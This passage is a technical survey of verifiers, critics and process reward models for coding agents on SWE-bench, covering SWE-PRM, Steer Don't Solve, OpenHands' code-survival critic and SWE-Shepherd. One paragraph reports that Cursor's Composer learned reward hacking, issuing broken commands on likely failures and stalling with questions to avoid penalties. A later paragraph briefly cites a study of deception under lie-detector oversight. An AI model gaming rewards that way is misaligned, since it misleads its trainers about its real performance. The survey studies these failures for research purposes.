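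For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues combined the score s with the test result. A successful attempt received a reward of 1 + s, a finished but failed one received s, and an unfinished one received −0.5 + s. Since s lies between 0 and 1, a failure could never receive more than a success. When all 16 attempts at a task finished and failed, tests alone would have given them equal rewards, and the agent would have learned nothing from them. Adding s could still give the better attempts higher rewards. The agent reached 54.8% on Verified with the combined reward and 51.8% with tests alone. With SWE-RM's score alone, it learned faster at first but ended up weaker than with the combination.

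Training with scores from a deliberately poor verifier left the agent at 12.0% on the Lite version of SWE-bench Live, a benchmark of more recent issues, compared with 20.0% when the reward came from tests. Poor calibration was again just one of the verifier's faults, since it also had a low AUC and had learned from only 5,000 attempts.

A yes/no score can be extended to a finer scale without training. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks an existing model to rate an attempt on a scale of 20 letters, then averages the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Using only the most likely rating loses information. On one database task, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale gave the correct and the faulty attempt the same rating in 88 of 100 trials. Averaging over 20 levels ranked the correct attempt higher in 77 trials and the faulty one higher in the other 23. On Verified,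 using this method to choose among attempts by three different models gave 78.2%, compared with 76.8% for the best of the three alone.

Kwok and colleagues also score unfinished attempts and propose the score as a measure of progress. The score's rank correlation with the step number was 0.848 in successful attempts and 0.769 in failed ones. Because it usually rises even when the agent is failing, it must partly reflect how long the agent has been working.

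### A supervisor with a list of errors

In September 2025, Shubham Gandhi and four other researchers introduced SWE-PRM in *When Agents Go Astray*. It is a process reward model in name, but it produces advice instead of a number. At intervals during the run, a general-purpose language model with no special training reads what the agent has done so far and checks it against a list of twelve errors. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, reprint the list, which has three groups:

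| Specification | Reasoning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a constraint of the task | Misunderstanding the problem | Losing focus on the task |
| Acting outside the assigned role | Choosing the wrong tool | Pursuing a goal that doesn't serve the task |
| Repeating completed steps | Inventing facts or tool output | Forgetting earlier findings |
| Continuing after the task is done | Missing or misreading information | Checking the work inadequately |

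For each error, the supervisor says whether it occurred and, if so, cites evidence from the run and proposes a way to recover. It then rates the run as "on track", "needs correction" or "critical intervention required", and writes general guidance. The agent reads this feedback before its next action.

The list describes patterns over several steps, which suits repository work better than asking whether each step is correct. In the seven-step repair, opening the irrelevant file once matches none of the errors, but opening it repeatedly would count as repetition. Submitting right after the first edit, without running the tests, would be a failure to check the work. Some entries, such as losing focus and pursuing the wrong goal, are hard to tell apart, and none measures how much a good step helped.

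In the follow-up, with Claude Opus 4.6 as supervisor and the original instructions, plus a reminder to submit when time was running out, Qwen3-32B went from solving 8.8% of Verified to 40.6%, and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B from 20.0% to 48.0%. The scores rose partly because the supervisor was writing the fixes. On 23 tasks in a 50-task sample, the Qwen agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final patch from the advice. When Gandhi and colleagues told Opus to give only high-level guidance, that happened on one task, and the resolve rates on the full benchmark fell to 26.8% and 38.2%.

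### Training a small adviser

*Steer, Don't Solve* trains a small adviser, because an expensive one that can solve the task itself is of limited use. The agents ran on 500 training tasks, and every five steps Opus wrote a short critique, naming errors and suggesting a direction without giving code or commands. Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to imitate these critiques.

After training to imitate a teacher model, the small student models were better at choosing which errors to flag than at deciding what to recommend. Another model judged 132 critiques and rated 67% of the teacher's as both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student's. It rated 53% of the student's as broadly correct but too vague, and 18% as recommending the wrong thing.

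To close this gap, Gandhi and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The 4-billion-parameter adviser wrote ten critiques at the same point in a run, and Opus picked the best and the worst. They kept a pair only if the better critique was both correct and clear and the worse one failed on at least one count. The loss for a pair is

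−log σ(β [log(π(f_c)/π_ref(f_c)) − log(π(f_r)/π_ref(f_r))]),

where f_c is the chosen critique, f_r the rejected one, π the adviser in training, π_ref a frozen copy from before this stage, and β a constant. The loss falls as the adviser becomes more likely to write the chosen critique and less likely to write the rejected one, compared with the frozen copy. The method never needs a number for how good a critique is.

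The table gives resolve rates on Verified, in percent, from the current version of the paper. An earlier abstract reported smaller gains.

| Agent | No adviser | Untrained 4B | 4B after both stages | 8B after imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8 | 10.2 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 25.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 14.8 | 13.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6 | 29.8 | 35.8 | 37.6 |
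| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4 | 16.8 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| o3-mini | 19.0 | 20.4 | 28.2 | 29.4 |

The better trained adviser added between 5.6 and 16.0 points for every agent. GLM-4.7-Flash gained the most, partly because it submitted its work more often, in 83.4% of runs with the 8B adviser compared with 36.0% without an adviser. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always submitted its work, so more frequent submission can't explain its gain. Advice raised the share of its patches that edited a relevant file from 57.4% to 75.8%. The untrained adviser gave the same reminders to submit but made GPT-OSS-120B perform worse, so the content of the advice mattered.

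In one Django task, the agent kept using a command that inserted a new copy of a method every time it ran. The trained adviser pointed out the repetition and told the agent to rewrite the file another way, and ten steps later the agent submitted a correct patch. Avoiding wasted steps can also offset the adviser's cost. With the 8B model, the total cost per task for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B fell from $0.08 to $0.03.

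Gandhi and colleagues tested advice every five and every ten steps and reported the better result for each combination, which slightly inflates the gains. The evidence from other programming languages is limited to 300 tasks, on which each Qwen agent gained 2.0 percentage points, or six more tasks solved. All six agents were weak by late-2026 standards, and a bad interruption could make a much stronger agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved.

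### Advice as a guide and as a reward

Written feedback shows the agent what to change. A drop in a critic's score from 0.60 to 0.45 indicates only that something may be wrong, but a message that the agent has run the same test three times points to a remedy, and a developer can check the claim in the log. Written feedback also doesn't require a calibrated score or access to the agent's weights.

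Written reasons add less when the model only has to choose between actions. Zou and colleagues trained one version of their verifier to give only a score and another to write out what it was looking for before scoring. With the MiniMax agent, the resolve rate was 76.93% for the score-only version and 77.20% for the written version, a difference well within the variation between runs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 73.20% and 74.27%. Writing also takes longer, because a language model produces words one at a time and a yes/no score needs only one. The agent then has to reread the advice at every later step while it stays in the context.

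Advice is awkward to use as a training reward. The three status ratings could become numbers, but the supervisor in *Steer, Don't Solve* is instructed to give the rating "on track" unless there is clear evidence of a problem, so most steps would get the same reward. An agent could also learn to avoid every error on the list without getting better at fixing bugs.

One way to get a reward from a written explanation is to ask for a verdict at the end, as Nebius did. Hu and Chong trained a 30-billion-parameter verifier to end with YES or NO, first by imitating GPT-5.5's comparisons of good and bad attempts and then by reinforcement learning on test results. Imitation brought its accuracy to 66%, no better than always answering YES, since 66% of the test attempts were successes. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 78%, but the verifier still correctly labeled only 64% of failures. If its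 verdicts replaced test results as the reward, more than a third of failed attempts would be rewarded as successes.

Another method, from *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), has the agent's own model compare the debugging in pairs of attempts at the same task that got the same test result. It turns these preferences into small extra rewards, limited so that a passing attempt always earns more than a failing one. The method improved Qwen agents with 14 and 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Live. It doesn't need scores to be comparable across tasks, but it depends on the agent recognizing debugging that is better than its own usual work.

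## A critic trained on what developers kept, March 2026

Most of the critics described so far learned to judge success from a benchmark's tests. People who use a coding agent on their own projects rarely have tests for a new request. They read the agent's changes, ask for corrections and decide which code to keep. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues, from OpenHands and two American universities, trained a critic on records of such work. It gives a single score to everything the agent did in response to a request, so it is coarser than a process reward model. It is relevant here because its labels measure progress by the code that developers kept.

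### From a request to a finish

A conversation with a coding agent can contain several requests, and the last may have little to do with the first. Wang and colleagues therefore split each conversation into segments. A segment starts with a message from the user, includes everything the agent does in response, and ends when the agent declares it has finished. A benchmark attempt is normally one segment, because nobody replies to the agent. The 38,241 real conversations yielded 151,837 segments, about four per conversation.

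Segments average 38,000 tokens, and training cuts the beginning off any that exceed the critic's 64,000-token limit. A tenth of the segments are 69,000 tokens or longer, so at least a tenth reach the critic without the user's request.

Wang and colleagues use two signals of what happened to the agent's work. Both depend on the pull request, a proposal to add a set of commits (saved changes) to a project, which the maintainers can merge or turn down. The merge label is 1 for every segment linked to a merged pull request, including segments whose code somebody later threw away. Code survival is calculated separately for each segment:

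survival = (lines from the segment's commits that are in the final merged change) / (all lines those commits added or modified).

Suppose a user asks for an export feature, and the agent makes one commit of 80 lines and another of 20. Before the merge, the user rewrites 20 lines of the first commit and 10 of the second, which leaves 60 and 10. The segment's survival is

(60 + 10) / (80 + 20) = 0.70.

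In the next segment, the agent adds 40 lines of caching code, which the user later removes. That segment's survival is 0/40 = 0. If the project merges the pull request, both segments get a merge label of 1.

A segment gets a survival label only if a commit clearly came from it. Wang and colleagues search the output of the agent's commands for evidence that the agent created a commit, and leave doubtful cases unlabeled. Only 5,349 segments (4%) have a survival label, and 9,750 (6%) have a merge label.

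### How much a kept line proves

The survival calculation matches lines by file, type of change and text. If a user moves a good function to another file before the merge, its lines count as lost. The score also doesn't account for how much the agent wrote. A one-line fix that stays in place scores 1, while a 400-line feature with 380 lines kept scores 0.95.

A deleted line may not have been a mistake, because users change their minds. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed agent-written code in 215 open-source repositories after the merge and classified 35.6% of the commits that modified it as bug fixes and 38.3% as improvements or new features. These shares don't apply directly to Wang and colleagues' measure, which stops at the merge, but the same ambiguity does. Survival also depends on how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*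 (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reanalyzed the code under 88 combinations of measurement choices. Code by the agent Devin seemed to need changing sooner than human code under some combinations but not others.

Merge decisions are noisy too. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed patches without knowing who had written them. They accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. After adjusting for this noise, METR still found that about half of the AI patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests would not be merged. A critic that predicts test results well could therefore be a poor guide to what maintainers accept. However, the agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to the reviews.

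### Twenty-four labels for every segment

To use the 96% of segments without a survival label, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model annotate all of them with 24 behavioral labels. Thirteen describe the agent's conduct, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action at least three times. Nine describe the user's next message, such as whether it contains a correction, a complaint or a request to undo the work. The other two record infrastructure failures. The input to o3 included the segment and any reply from the user, but not the pull request's outcome.

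The critic is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with one output for success and others for the behavioral labels. OpenHands trained all of its weights, without LoRA. The training loss covers success and behavior on segments with a survival label, and only behavior on the rest. All the outputs share the same internal representation. To predict that an agent skipped its tests, the model has to represent what the agent did to check its work, which may also help it predict success.

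The training data contained 4,266 real segments with survival labels and 4,238 SWE-Gym attempts with test results, so about half of the success labels still came from tests.

The trained critic takes about 1.1 seconds per segment, compared with 17 seconds for o3. Its average AUC for reproducing o3's labels of agent behavior and infrastructure failures is 0.78. The critic does best on repeated failed actions (0.94) and less well on ignored instructions (0.70). These figures measure agreement with o3's labels, which may be wrong.

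Wang and colleagues also checked whether the labels correlate with success. The table shows the percentage-point difference in success rate between segments with and without each label.

| Label | Two benchmarks | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 and −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 and −14 | −1 |
| Misunderstood the request | −25 and −16 | −5 |
| Repeated a failed action | −20 and −19 | +6 |
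| User asks to undo the work | – | −13 |

Behavior that correlates with failure on benchmarks correlates only weakly with failure in real use, and repeating a failed action even correlates with slightly more success. One possible reason is that users can finish a feature the agent left incomplete and keep the agent's code.

### Predicting what developers keep

The researchers tested their critics on real segments held out from training. The table gives each critic's AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5.

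| Training data | AUC for merging | AUC for survival |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| With real outcomes | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| With real outcomes and behavioral labels | 0.58 | 0.51 to 0.69 |

The critic trained only on benchmark attempts was no better than guessing. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to the messiness of real work, where goals change during a conversation and code has to pass review. That is plausible given METR's results, but this critic was also weak on benchmarks, with an AUC of only 0.59 on SWE-bench, and it was trained on just 4,238 attempts. A critic that judged benchmark attempts well might do better on real work.

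Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is a better training signal than merging, because their best survival critic reached 0.69 and the matching merge critic 0.58. Without the behavioral labels, however, the two signals are nearly equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. Adding the labels worsened predictions of merging and improved predictions of survival in only one of three versions, which differed in how they used the survival number. The critics also predicted different outcomes, so part of any gap could come from one outcome being easier to predict.

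### Choosing among eight attempts

The selection test used eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On 148 tasks, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so the choice of attempt affected the result. Random selection solved 57.9% of these tasks. Selection by a critic trained on survival without the behavioral labels solved 63.6%, and selection by the best critic trained with them solved 73.8%. Over all 500 tasks, the best critic raised the solve rate from 73.2% with random selection to 77.8%.

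The results look different when the two agents are considered separately. The next table gives the gain over random choice in percentage points. "Strict" critics learned a yes/no label that is yes only if every line survived, while "lenient" critics learned one that is yes if at least half the lines survived.

| Critic | Sonnet, 4 attempts | Opus, 4 attempts | Both, 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
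| Benchmark attempts only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival, no behavioral labels | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Behavioral labels, strict yes/no | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Behavioral labels, lenient yes/no | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Behavioral labels, squared error | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Without the behavioral labels, the survival critic did better than chance on Sonnet's attempts and worse than chance on Opus's. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the critic had learned patterns specific to one agent. Only the strict critic gained clearly on both agents' attempts. Even its gains of 3.9 and 2.6 points are small, because chance alone can shift a success rate by about 4 points in a test on at most 148 tasks.

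The larger gains in the last column are weaker evidence that the critics rate individual attempts accurately. The lenient critic did about as well as a random pick when choosing among either agent's attempts alone, but it gained 14.2 points when choosing from both agents' attempts together. Most of that gain must come from choosing between the agents. The critic may have identified which agent did better on each task, or it may have favored the same agent throughout.

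Always preferring one agent could produce results close to the critics'. Suppose the squared-error critic always picked the weaker agent and chose among its attempts at random. The critic's 45.6% result would then be that agent's success rate on the 148 tasks. Since the two agents average 57.9%, the stronger one would succeed 70.2% of the time. Always taking an attempt by the stronger agent, without reading any code, would therefore come close to the 72.1% and 73.8% of the two yes/no critics. Comparing the critics with that rule would show how much they add.

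Wang and colleagues also tested early stopping, in which the agents make one attempt at a time and stop at the first one the critic scores above 0.5. The strict critic gained 17.7 points over random choice and needed 1.35 attempts on average, 83% fewer than always making eight. Even the benchmark-only critic, which did worse than chance at picking among eight attempts, gained 12.9 points here. The critic without behavioral labels gained 19.1 points with 1.76 attempts, so the labels reduced the number of attempts in this test but didn't improve the result.

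### Squared error against yes or no

The three critics with behavioral labels learned different targets from the same survival numbers. For the segment with survival 0.70, the target is 0 for the strict critic, 1 for the lenient critic, and 0.70 for the squared-error critic. The strict critic solved 73.8% of the 148 tasks, the lenient critic 72.1%, and the squared-error critic 45.6%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that selection needs a calibrated ranking more than a close numerical fit. But training with squared error teaches a critic to predict the average label, which is a sensible number to rank by. The squared-error critic also separated successes from failures on SWE-bench as well as the strict critic did, with an AUC of 0.62 for both. It did slightly better than chance within each agent's attempts and fell far behind only when attempts from different agents were pooled. The choice of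 loss function may have mainly affected which agent's style the critic scored higher.

Yes/no losses weren't better in general on the real segments either. The strict critic's AUC was 0.69, but the lenient critic, which used the same kind of loss, reached only 0.54, close to the 0.51 for squared error. Where the researchers set the cutoff between yes and no apparently mattered more than the type of loss.

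Survival is also a poor test of regression because it is so often exactly 1. Wang and colleagues found this value in 3,673 of at most 5,349 labeled segments, or more than two thirds. A model can therefore get a fairly low squared error by predicting a high number for every segment.

Joint training may have made this worse. If the success output passes through the function σ, which keeps it between 0 and 1, the two losses push on the number before σ with a force of

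p − y for the yes/no loss, and 2(p − y)p(1 − p) for squared error,

where p is the prediction and y the label. When a critic predicts 0.90 for a segment with survival 0, the yes/no loss pushes with 0.90 and squared error with only 0.16. Success labels were already rare compared with the behavioral ones, so a weak push could leave the success output poorly trained. The researchers could have tested this by training a squared-error critic without the behavioral labels, or by giving the success loss more weight, but they report neither.

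Experiments in mathematics suggest the opposite. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, trained ordinary step scorers with several losses on Math-Shepherd's labels for nearly 400,000 solutions. Scorers trained with squared error picked better solutions than those trained with the yes/no loss in 16 of 18 comparisons, by 2.6 points on average. At locating the first wrong step, they did better on one set of problems and worse on three.

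Some researchers do favor classification for value models, in a form that keeps the number. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, divide the range of possible values into bins and have the model predict a probability for each. The target is a narrow bell curve around the true value. With bins 0.1 wide and their usual setting, a survival of 0.70 would put 41% of the target in each of the two bins next to it and about 9% in each of the next two. The prediction is the average of the bin centers z_i, weighted by the predicted probabilities p_i:

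V = Σ p_i z_i.

This method did better than squared error in video games, chess, robot control and a word game. Farebrother and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the method's tolerance of noisy targets, which is relevant here because survival labels are noisy.

*Start Classifying* (2026) tested the idea on critics that guide the training of language models in mathematics. Replacing squared error with bins raised the average success rate from 15.9% to 18.7%. A plain two-class loss gave 15.5%, though it helped the model solve more problems at least once in 256 tries. According to the paper, squared error aims at the right value, and the difficulty lies in optimization and calibration. Wang and colleagues did not try bins; they compared squared error with two methods that discard most of the information in the survival number. Because they used one small model and few labels, their result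 is a reason to be careful with squared error in this setup, but weak evidence about regression critics in general.

### Survival as a reward

Wang and colleagues also used survival to choose training data for an agent. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,673 segments, chosen in three ways, and tested it on Verified.

| Training segments | Tasks solved, of 500 | Resolve rate |
|---|---|---|
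| None | 233 | 46.6% |
| Random | 231 | 46.2% |
| Highest critic scores | 239 | 47.8% |
| Survival of exactly 1 | 252 | 50.4% |

The model trained on segments the critic selected solved six more tasks than the original model, too few to rule out chance. The model trained on segments selected by recorded code survival solved 19 more than the original. But those segments all contain a commit that reached a merged pull request, while random segments may contain no finished code. Random segments with commits would have been a better control for the effect of survival.

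Rewarding an agent directly for code that people keep brings other problems. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding model on users' responses. In a live comparison, the share of edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%. But Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid commands, and the model learned to issue a broken command on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a bad reward. Later it began asking questions to put off risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it hadn't written. The survival label has a similar gap, since a segment without a commit gets no label. An agent trained on it could score well by committing only small, safe changes.

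OpenHands now offers the critic in its products as an experimental feature. According to OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)*, users can have the agent revise its work if the success score is below 60%, or if the critic gives any single problem, such as insufficient testing, a probability above 75%. *Critic (Experimental)* also describes a setting that scores every action, but by default the critic runs only when the agent sends a message or finishes. Wang and colleagues trained the critic on whole segments and tested it on finished attempts, so there is little evidence of what its score means halfway through a repair.

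## Hand-scored steps and a cheaply trained reward model: SWE-Shepherd, April 2026

Code survival scores a whole segment of work with one number and depends on users keeping or deleting what the agent wrote. In April 2026, Dihan and Khan tried a cheaper source of labels with SWE-Shepherd. They wrote rules for what counts as a useful action, scored the steps of benchmark attempts by those rules, and trained a language model to predict the scores. The model then helped an agent choose its actions on SWE-bench Verified. The guided agent took fewer steps than the unguided one but cost more and solved slightly fewer tasks. The average step reward was almost the same in successful and failed attempts.

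### Points for each action

Dihan and Khan started from trajectories on 1,794 SWE-bench tasks. That is the number left when the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified are removed from the full benchmark of 2,294, so they presumably kept Verified for testing. This would keep the test issues out of the training data, but the test would still be easier for the reward model than one on new software, because all the tasks come from the same 12 repositories.

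The rewards cover five things: whether a command executes successfully, whether the agent opens relevant files, whether it edits the target files, what the tests show, and whether the agent avoids repeating itself. A step's label also includes the rewards of later steps, through the discounted sum

R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … + γ^(T−t) r_T,

which Dihan and Khan scale to between 0 and 1. The sum gives a search some credit for what it leads to. With γ = 0.9, a point that the agent earns for an edit two steps later adds 0.81 to the search's label before scaling.

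Each training sample contains the issue, the agent's recent history, a candidate action and its score. The dataset has over 15,000 samples from 1,794 tasks, or a little more than eight per task, which is fewer than the number of steps in a typical attempt by the agents tested later. The model was therefore probably trained on few cases where one attempt at an issue succeeded and another failed.

The paper omits the weights of the five rewards, the value of γ, the base model and the rank of the adapters used in training, so readers can't recompute the labels or repeat the training exactly.

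A program can apply such rules to a finished attempt but not to a candidate action, which has no output yet, and during a live run the agent isn't told which files matter. On a benchmark, labels written afterwards can use the gold patch, which shows which files the developers changed. The reward model has to predict which files matter from the issue and the history. If it does this well, it has learned something useful about where a fix belongs.

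A model that fitted these labels perfectly would predict how many points the agent will collect, on average, after an action. This is an action value for the hand-written rewards, not for passing the tests, so it predicts whether the fix will work only to the extent that collecting points correlates with solving the issue.

SWE-Shepherd extends an idea from *Web-Shepherd*, which introduced a process reward model for agents that operate websites. That model was trained on 40,000 pairs of better and worse steps, together with written checklists. On a benchmark of web tasks, GPT-4o-mini scored 10.9 points higher when Web-Shepherd checked its actions than when it checked its own, at a tenth of the cost. The training pairs teach the model to pick the better of two actions in the same situation, which it also has to do during a run. SWE-Shepherd's labels instead score each action separately.

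### Small matrices beside frozen ones

Dihan and Khan describe their reward model as lightweight. They reduce the resources needed to train it by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and its 4-bit variant, QLoRA, which adapt a large model without updating most of its weights.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

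W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where r is the rank and α is a constant that sets the size of the change. Take a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which has 16,777,216 weights. With r = 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights, or 1/128 of the original number. The price is that the change to W can use only 16 independent directions, whereas full fine-tuning could use up to 4,096.

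Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes starting A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, developers can add BA to W once and use the result like an ordinary fine-tuned model. Alternatively, they can keep one copy of the base model and load different adapters for different tasks.

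Besides the weights, training with Adam, the usual optimizer, requires memory for a gradient and two running averages for every weight it updates. Here is the arithmetic for a model with 7 billion weights.

| Stored during training | Full fine-tuning | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own weights | 14 GB at 16 bits | 3.5 GB at 4 bits |
| Adapter weights (about 42 million) | – | 0.08 GB |
| Gradients at 16 bits | 14 GB | 0.08 GB |
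| Two running averages at 32 bits | 56 GB | 0.34 GB |
| Total | 84 GB | 4.0 GB |

The total for QLoRA is slightly too low because the 4-bit format also stores scale factors and some layers usually stay at higher precision. Both totals leave out the intermediate results the model stores while processing text. These grow with input length, so giving the reward model only the recent history also saves memory.

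QLoRA divides the frozen weights into small blocks, gives each block its own scale factor, and rounds each weight to one of the 16 levels that four bits can represent. It converts the weights back to higher precision whenever the model needs them for a calculation. Rounding would be a problem if training had to update these weights, because most updates would be smaller than the gap between two levels. Instead, training updates only the adapters, which stay at higher precision.

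LoRA also saves some computation. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning does three multiplications of about equal size: one to compute the output, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out how the matrix should change. LoRA replaces the third with much smaller calculations for A and B. Thinking Machines Lab estimates that this leaves slightly more than two thirds of the work. QLoRA loses some of this saving because it has to convert the stored weights.

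### The new output layer

A reward model that predicts a number also needs the scalar head described earlier. Developers train this layer in full rather than with LoRA, because LoRA makes a limited change to weights that are already useful, and a new head's weights are random.

An adapter wouldn't reduce the number of weights to train here either. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,096 weights and one constant. A rank-16 adapter would need one matrix with 16 × 4,096 weights and another with 16, or 65,552 in total, which is sixteen times as many as the head has. The extra rank would also be pointless, because the head's weight matrix has a single row and so can't have a rank above 1.

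In Hugging Face's widely used libraries, developers list layers such as a new classification head under a setting called `modules_to_save`. All the parameters in the listed layers are then updated alongside the adapter, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. If developers leave the head out, the software doesn't save it, according to the *PEFT documentation*, and the next time they load the model, the trained adapter's vectors would go to a different head with random weights.

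### Whether adapters make worse reward models

SWE-Shepherd's weak results could come from training its reward model with adapters, so it matters whether adapters usually make a reward model less accurate. The most direct evidence is from *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which compares reward models trained at Google with and without adapters. One of its tasks, judging actions in a phone's user interface, resembles judging an agent's steps. The table gives accuracy in percent for the paper's largest and smallest text models, S and XXS.

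| Reward model | Harmless answers | Helpful answers | Summaries | Interface actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, all weights trained | 76.6 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 93.1 |
| S, LoRA rank 16 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 77.0 | 92.2 |
| S, LoRA rank 4 | 78.7 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 91.2 |
| S, LoRA rank 1 | 76.0 | 80.9 | 77.2 | 90.8 |
| XXS, all weights trained | 73.4 | 80.2 | 75.4 | 84.4 |
| XXS, LoRA rank 4 | – | 77.8 | 73.2 | 85.8 |

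Adapters used 43% to 74% as much peak memory as full training and trained 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast. On the large model, full training usually scored higher, but only by one or two points, and rank-4 adapters beat it on two tasks. Accuracy on harmless answers varied by nearly four points across ranks, with no consistent trend, so many of the smaller gaps may be noise. Sidahmed and colleagues conclude that adapters match full training on large models and fall slightly short on small ones, but the smallest model judged interface actions better with adapters than with full training.

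An experiment from October 2026 suggests that the learning rate explains many of these gaps. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues used full fine-tuning and LoRA to train 400-million-parameter models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, training the new classification head in full under both methods. At learning rates chosen in advance, an encoder (a model that reads text in both directions) averaged 84.6% accuracy with full fine-tuning and 82.6% with LoRA over 15 runs each. After they used the same search to find a better rate for each method, LoRA reached 84.4% and full fine-tuning 84.1%, which counts as equal under a two-point margin fixed before the runs.

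A badly chosen learning rate hurt LoRA much more than full fine-tuning. At five times the original rate, LoRA's accuracy fell to 68.0% in the search, while full fine-tuning still reached 83.2%. Alderete and colleagues did not repeat the search for the decoder, a type of model that processes text only from left to right and is the basis for most reward models. At the original rates, full fine-tuning scored 2.75 points higher than LoRA on the decoder.

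Results from scoring tasks outside safety are similar. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a model that ranks products for online shoppers, did slightly better with adapters than with full fine-tuning on all three parts of its development data, by 0.6 to 0.9 points. The SWE-Gym verifier described earlier also picked better patches when Pan and colleagues trained it with LoRA.

Rounding the frozen weights to 4 bits, as QLoRA does, could also reduce accuracy. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a study of how to discourage a language model from deceiving users, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 4-bit frozen weights, adapters and a linear head. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the trained system's rate of undetected deception was the same as with 16-bit weights, within the error bars. This result reflects the whole training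 process, so it is only indirect evidence about the reward model's accuracy. The memory saving mattered more at 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits the weights alone would take 810 GB, more than the 640 GB on the machine's eight graphics processors, but at 4 bits they take about 203 GB.

There is a counterexample, but it concerns the policy, the model that receives the rewards. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a policy trained on the strongest of three reward signals scored 0.330 with full fine-tuning and 0.295 with LoRA. Policies trained on the other two signals also scored 0.295 with LoRA, so LoRA hid the differences between the rewards.

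SWE-Shepherd's adapters probably had enough capacity for its small dataset. Thinking Machines Lab finds that LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning when the adapters cover all the layers and have more capacity than the data require, and cites an estimate that a network can store about two bits per parameter. Recording 15,000 labels to two decimal places takes about 100,000 bits. By that estimate, the rank-16 adapter on the single matrix above could store about 262,000 bits. A full set of adapters could store the labels many times over, so overfitting is a more likely problem than a lack of capacity. A poor learning rate could still have hurt the model, but better training would only have made it reproduce the hand-written scores more closely.

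### Fewer steps at a higher price

Dihan and Khan tested the reward model on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with OpenAI's gpt-5-mini generating the actions. The reward model scored candidate actions and guided the agent toward the higher-scoring ones, as in one-step lookahead. The baseline was mini-SWE-agent, an agent of about 100 lines of code. One of its developers, klieret, lists its score on Verified as 77%. It probably scored lower here because the language model was smaller.

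| | Unguided | Guided by SWE-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 57% | 51% |
| Average steps | 15.2 | 12.2 |
| Average cost per task | $0.029 | $0.053 |
| Cost per step | $0.0019 | $0.0043 |
| Cost per solved task | $0.051 | $0.104 |

The last two rows follow from the others. Guidance cut the number of steps by a fifth, but each step cost more than twice as much, probably because the agent had to write several candidates. Two unguided attempts at each task would cost $0.058, nearly the same as one guided attempt. Even picking one of the two at random would keep the unguided agent's success rate at 57% on average.

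The lower success rate could easily be chance. If the two sets of runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.57 × 0.43/100 + 0.51 × 0.49/100) = 0.070,

or about 7 points, so the gap of 6 points is smaller than one standard error. An approximate 95% interval runs from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 8. Comparing the same tasks with and without guidance could reduce this uncertainty. Even then, the gap would pass the usual 5% threshold only if guidance lost six tasks and gained none. If it lost seven and gained one, chance would produce a gap at least as large about 7% of the time.

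To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points, Dihan and Khan would need about 1,080 independent runs of each kind, slightly more than two passes over all 500 Verified tasks. At the costs in the table, this larger test would come to less than $90.

The small gap in step rewards is harder to explain away. They averaged 0.489 on solved tasks and 0.482 on unsolved ones. How well the average separates the two groups depends on how much it varies between attempts. If its standard deviation were 0.05, a randomly chosen solved attempt would have a higher average than a randomly chosen unsolved one only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With 51 solved and 49 unsolved attempts, the gap of 0.007 would also be smaller than its standard error of 0.010.

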